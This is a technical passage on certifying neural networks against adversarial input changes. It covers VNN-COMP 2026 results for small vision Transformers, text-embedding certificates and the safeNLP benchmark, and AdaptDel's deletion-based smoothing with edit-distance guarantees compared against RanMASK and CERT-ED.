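The latest results come from the annual verification competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Its vision Transformer benchmark has two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, one with two layers and one with three. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 59.78% and 62.21%. Both use batch normalisation instead of LayerNorm. After training, batch normalisation multiplies by fixed numbers, so the verifier doesn't have to bound a division by a number that varies with the input.

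Each program had to prove within 100 seconds that no l-infinity change of up to 1/255 alters the prediction. The test used 100 images for each network.

| Program | Cases it reported as proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's perfect score is hard to trust. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had excluded images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example, and it warns that the remaining cases may not expose a verifier that issues false proofs. No program found a counterexample, so none of ACT's proofs could be shown to be false. On other benchmarks ACT had ten incorrect results, and on the CIFAR-100 networks it proved only 35 cases, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. The most credible figure for the state of the art is therefore 123 of 200, or 61.5%. Vibecheck scored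 almost as high, although its developers produced it in two months, mostly by directing an AI coding assistant.

The 61.5% figure is not a certified accuracy, because it doesn't cover the images that the networks misclassify. The team also removed every image that a basic linear relaxation could already certify, so the share is lower than it would be among all images without a known adversarial example.

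The number of parameters is not the main obstacle. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the cases for two residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters on CIFAR-100, and all 18 cases for a convolutional network with 138 million. These benchmarks differ in other ways, and some of the 18 cases allow only one pixel to change. The number of inputs that can vary also matters a lot. Another benchmark contains image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, and some of these generators include a vision Transformer. The two best programs settled 20 of its 21 cases, but only five inputs vary in each case, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

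### A radius around an embedding is not a number of words

An attacker on a text classifier types words, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any word. A certified ball around "good" may contain no other word, and then the certificate covers no substitutions. Or it may contain an unrelated word but not a close synonym. In the one-layer Yelp classifier, the average certified radius is 0.483, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many words lie within that distance.

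A single substitution can be checked exactly, without any relaxation, by running the model on every possible replacement. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, this takes 30,000 runs for one position. Shi and colleagues searched the vocabulary this way to find the nearest word that changes the label. Checking every combination of replacements at two positions takes 900 million runs, so verifiers try to enclose all the permitted replacements in one region.

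The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP shows what such a region covers. Its designers generated variants of each sentence by changing characters, changing words and paraphrasing. They used Sentence-BERT, a Transformer that summarises sentences, to represent each variant by 30 numbers, then took the smallest box containing the results. The verifier must prove that every point in the box belongs to the right class. Ladner and colleagues report that two programs settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

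A counterexample in this benchmark may be a point that no sentence produces, so it doesn't prove that an attack exists. A proof covers all the generated variants, but a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. The network being verified is a two-layer classifier with about 4,000 parameters that receives the output of Sentence-BERT, not a Transformer.

Inserting or deleting a word causes a further difficulty because it changes the number of tokens and shifts all the later ones. A ball around a sequence of fixed length contains only sequences of that length, so it excludes these edits.

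### Voting over texts with words removed

Randomized smoothing can instead measure changes to a text by edit distance, the smallest number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one text into another. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) removes a random selection of words from a text, classifies what is left, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common answer.

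Suppose that each word disappears with probability d and that an attacker has replaced r words. With probability dʳ, all the replaced words disappear, and the shortened texts then look just like those from the original. The attacker can therefore lower the winning class's vote share s by at most 1 − dʳ, and the answer is safe while

$$s - (1 - d^{\,r}) > \tfrac12 .$$

If d is 0.9 and the winning class has 90% of the votes, this holds for up to four replaced words, and for only six even if the vote is unanimous. The same reasoning covers insertions, because the inserted words usually disappear too, and deletions, because the original text often loses the same words. With 90% of the votes, substitutions are the hardest edits to certify, so the limit of four applies to any mix of edits.

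A higher deletion rate certifies more edits but leaves the classifier fewer words to work with. Long texts tolerate deletion better, so AdaptDel raises the rate with length. On Yelp, where reviews average 134 words, it keeps about 13 words of any review at least that long. For a 500-word review, the deletion rate is 97.4%, at which a unanimous vote certifies up to 26 substitutions. The proof is harder than for a fixed rate, because inserting a word also changes the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues therefore compute the worst result that any classifier with the observed vote share could give on the edited text.

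They compared AdaptDel with two earlier methods. CERT-ED deletes words at a fixed rate. RanMASK hides words behind a mask symbol, which preserves the length of the text, so its certificates cover only substitutions. AdaptDel+, a version of AdaptDel, chooses the deletion rate for each range of text lengths by testing on training data. All the methods use RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters. The table gives results for Yelp, where the task is to predict one of five ratings.

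| Method | Certified edits | Clean accuracy | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without voting | None | 69.25% | – |
| RanMASK | Substitutions | 57.15% | 0.61 |
| CERT-ED | All three kinds | 58.57% | 0.75 |
| AdaptDel | All three kinds | 56.98% | 0.99 |
| AdaptDel+ | All three kinds | 56.22% | 0.77 |

Voting lowers clean accuracy by 11 to 13 points, and the average certificate covers at most one edit. These averages count misclassified reviews as zero, and among correctly classified reviews AdaptDel's mean is about 1.7 edits. Longer texts and easier tasks give better results. On SpamAssassin, a collection of emails averaging 228 words, RanMASK certifies a mean of 2.33 substitutions with 86.87% accuracy, compared with 93.48% for RoBERTa without voting.

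Huang and colleagues emphasise that AdaptDel and AdaptDel+ increase the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A single edit can produce about ten million different texts, so each additional certified edit adds roughly seven orders of magnitude, and 30 orders correspond to only about four more edits. They also report that the mean certified radius rises by more than 50% on average across their datasets, but on Yelp it is 32% larger than CERT-ED's for AdaptDel and only 3% larger for AdaptDel+.

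Each document takes 1,000 passes through the model for the label and another 4,000 for the certificate. At a deletion rate of 90%, the shortened texts contain a tenth of the words, so the model processes about 500 times as many words as for one ordinary prediction. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence for each text, whereas Gaussian smoothing of images typically uses 99.9%. The developer also has to fine-tune the model on texts with missing words.

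Edit distance is also an imperfect measure of meaning, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Inserting "not" into a short review is one edit, but it can reverse the review's sentiment. A certificate that covers this edit proves that the classifier will give the edited review the same label as the original, even if that label is now wrong.

The single-pass Lipschitz method of Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher avoids the sampling, but Huang and colleagues note that it works only for convolutional classifiers. They describe its accuracy and certified robustness as significantly lower than those of voting.

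### Evidence for large language models

Bound propagation gives a deterministic certificate and can do so without changing the trained weights. But the Transformers in the VNN-COMP image benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters, and the best credible program left more than a third of the selected cases unsolved. Voting doesn't require analyzing the layers, so it has produced certificates for a model about 1,600 times larger. Each of these certificates, however, has a small chance of being wrong and takes thousands of passes through the model.

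Neither approach has certified a large language model in the experiments described here. Duong, Le and Nguyen present *ZonoGPT* (2026) as a step towards verifying large GPT models with zonotopes. Huang and colleagues name large language models as a possible application of AdaptDel, but in all four of their tasks RoBERTa chooses from a short list of labels, and their theorem covers a vote among fixed classes. A chatbot can phrase the same answer in many ways, so researchers would have to define which replies count as the same before counting votes.
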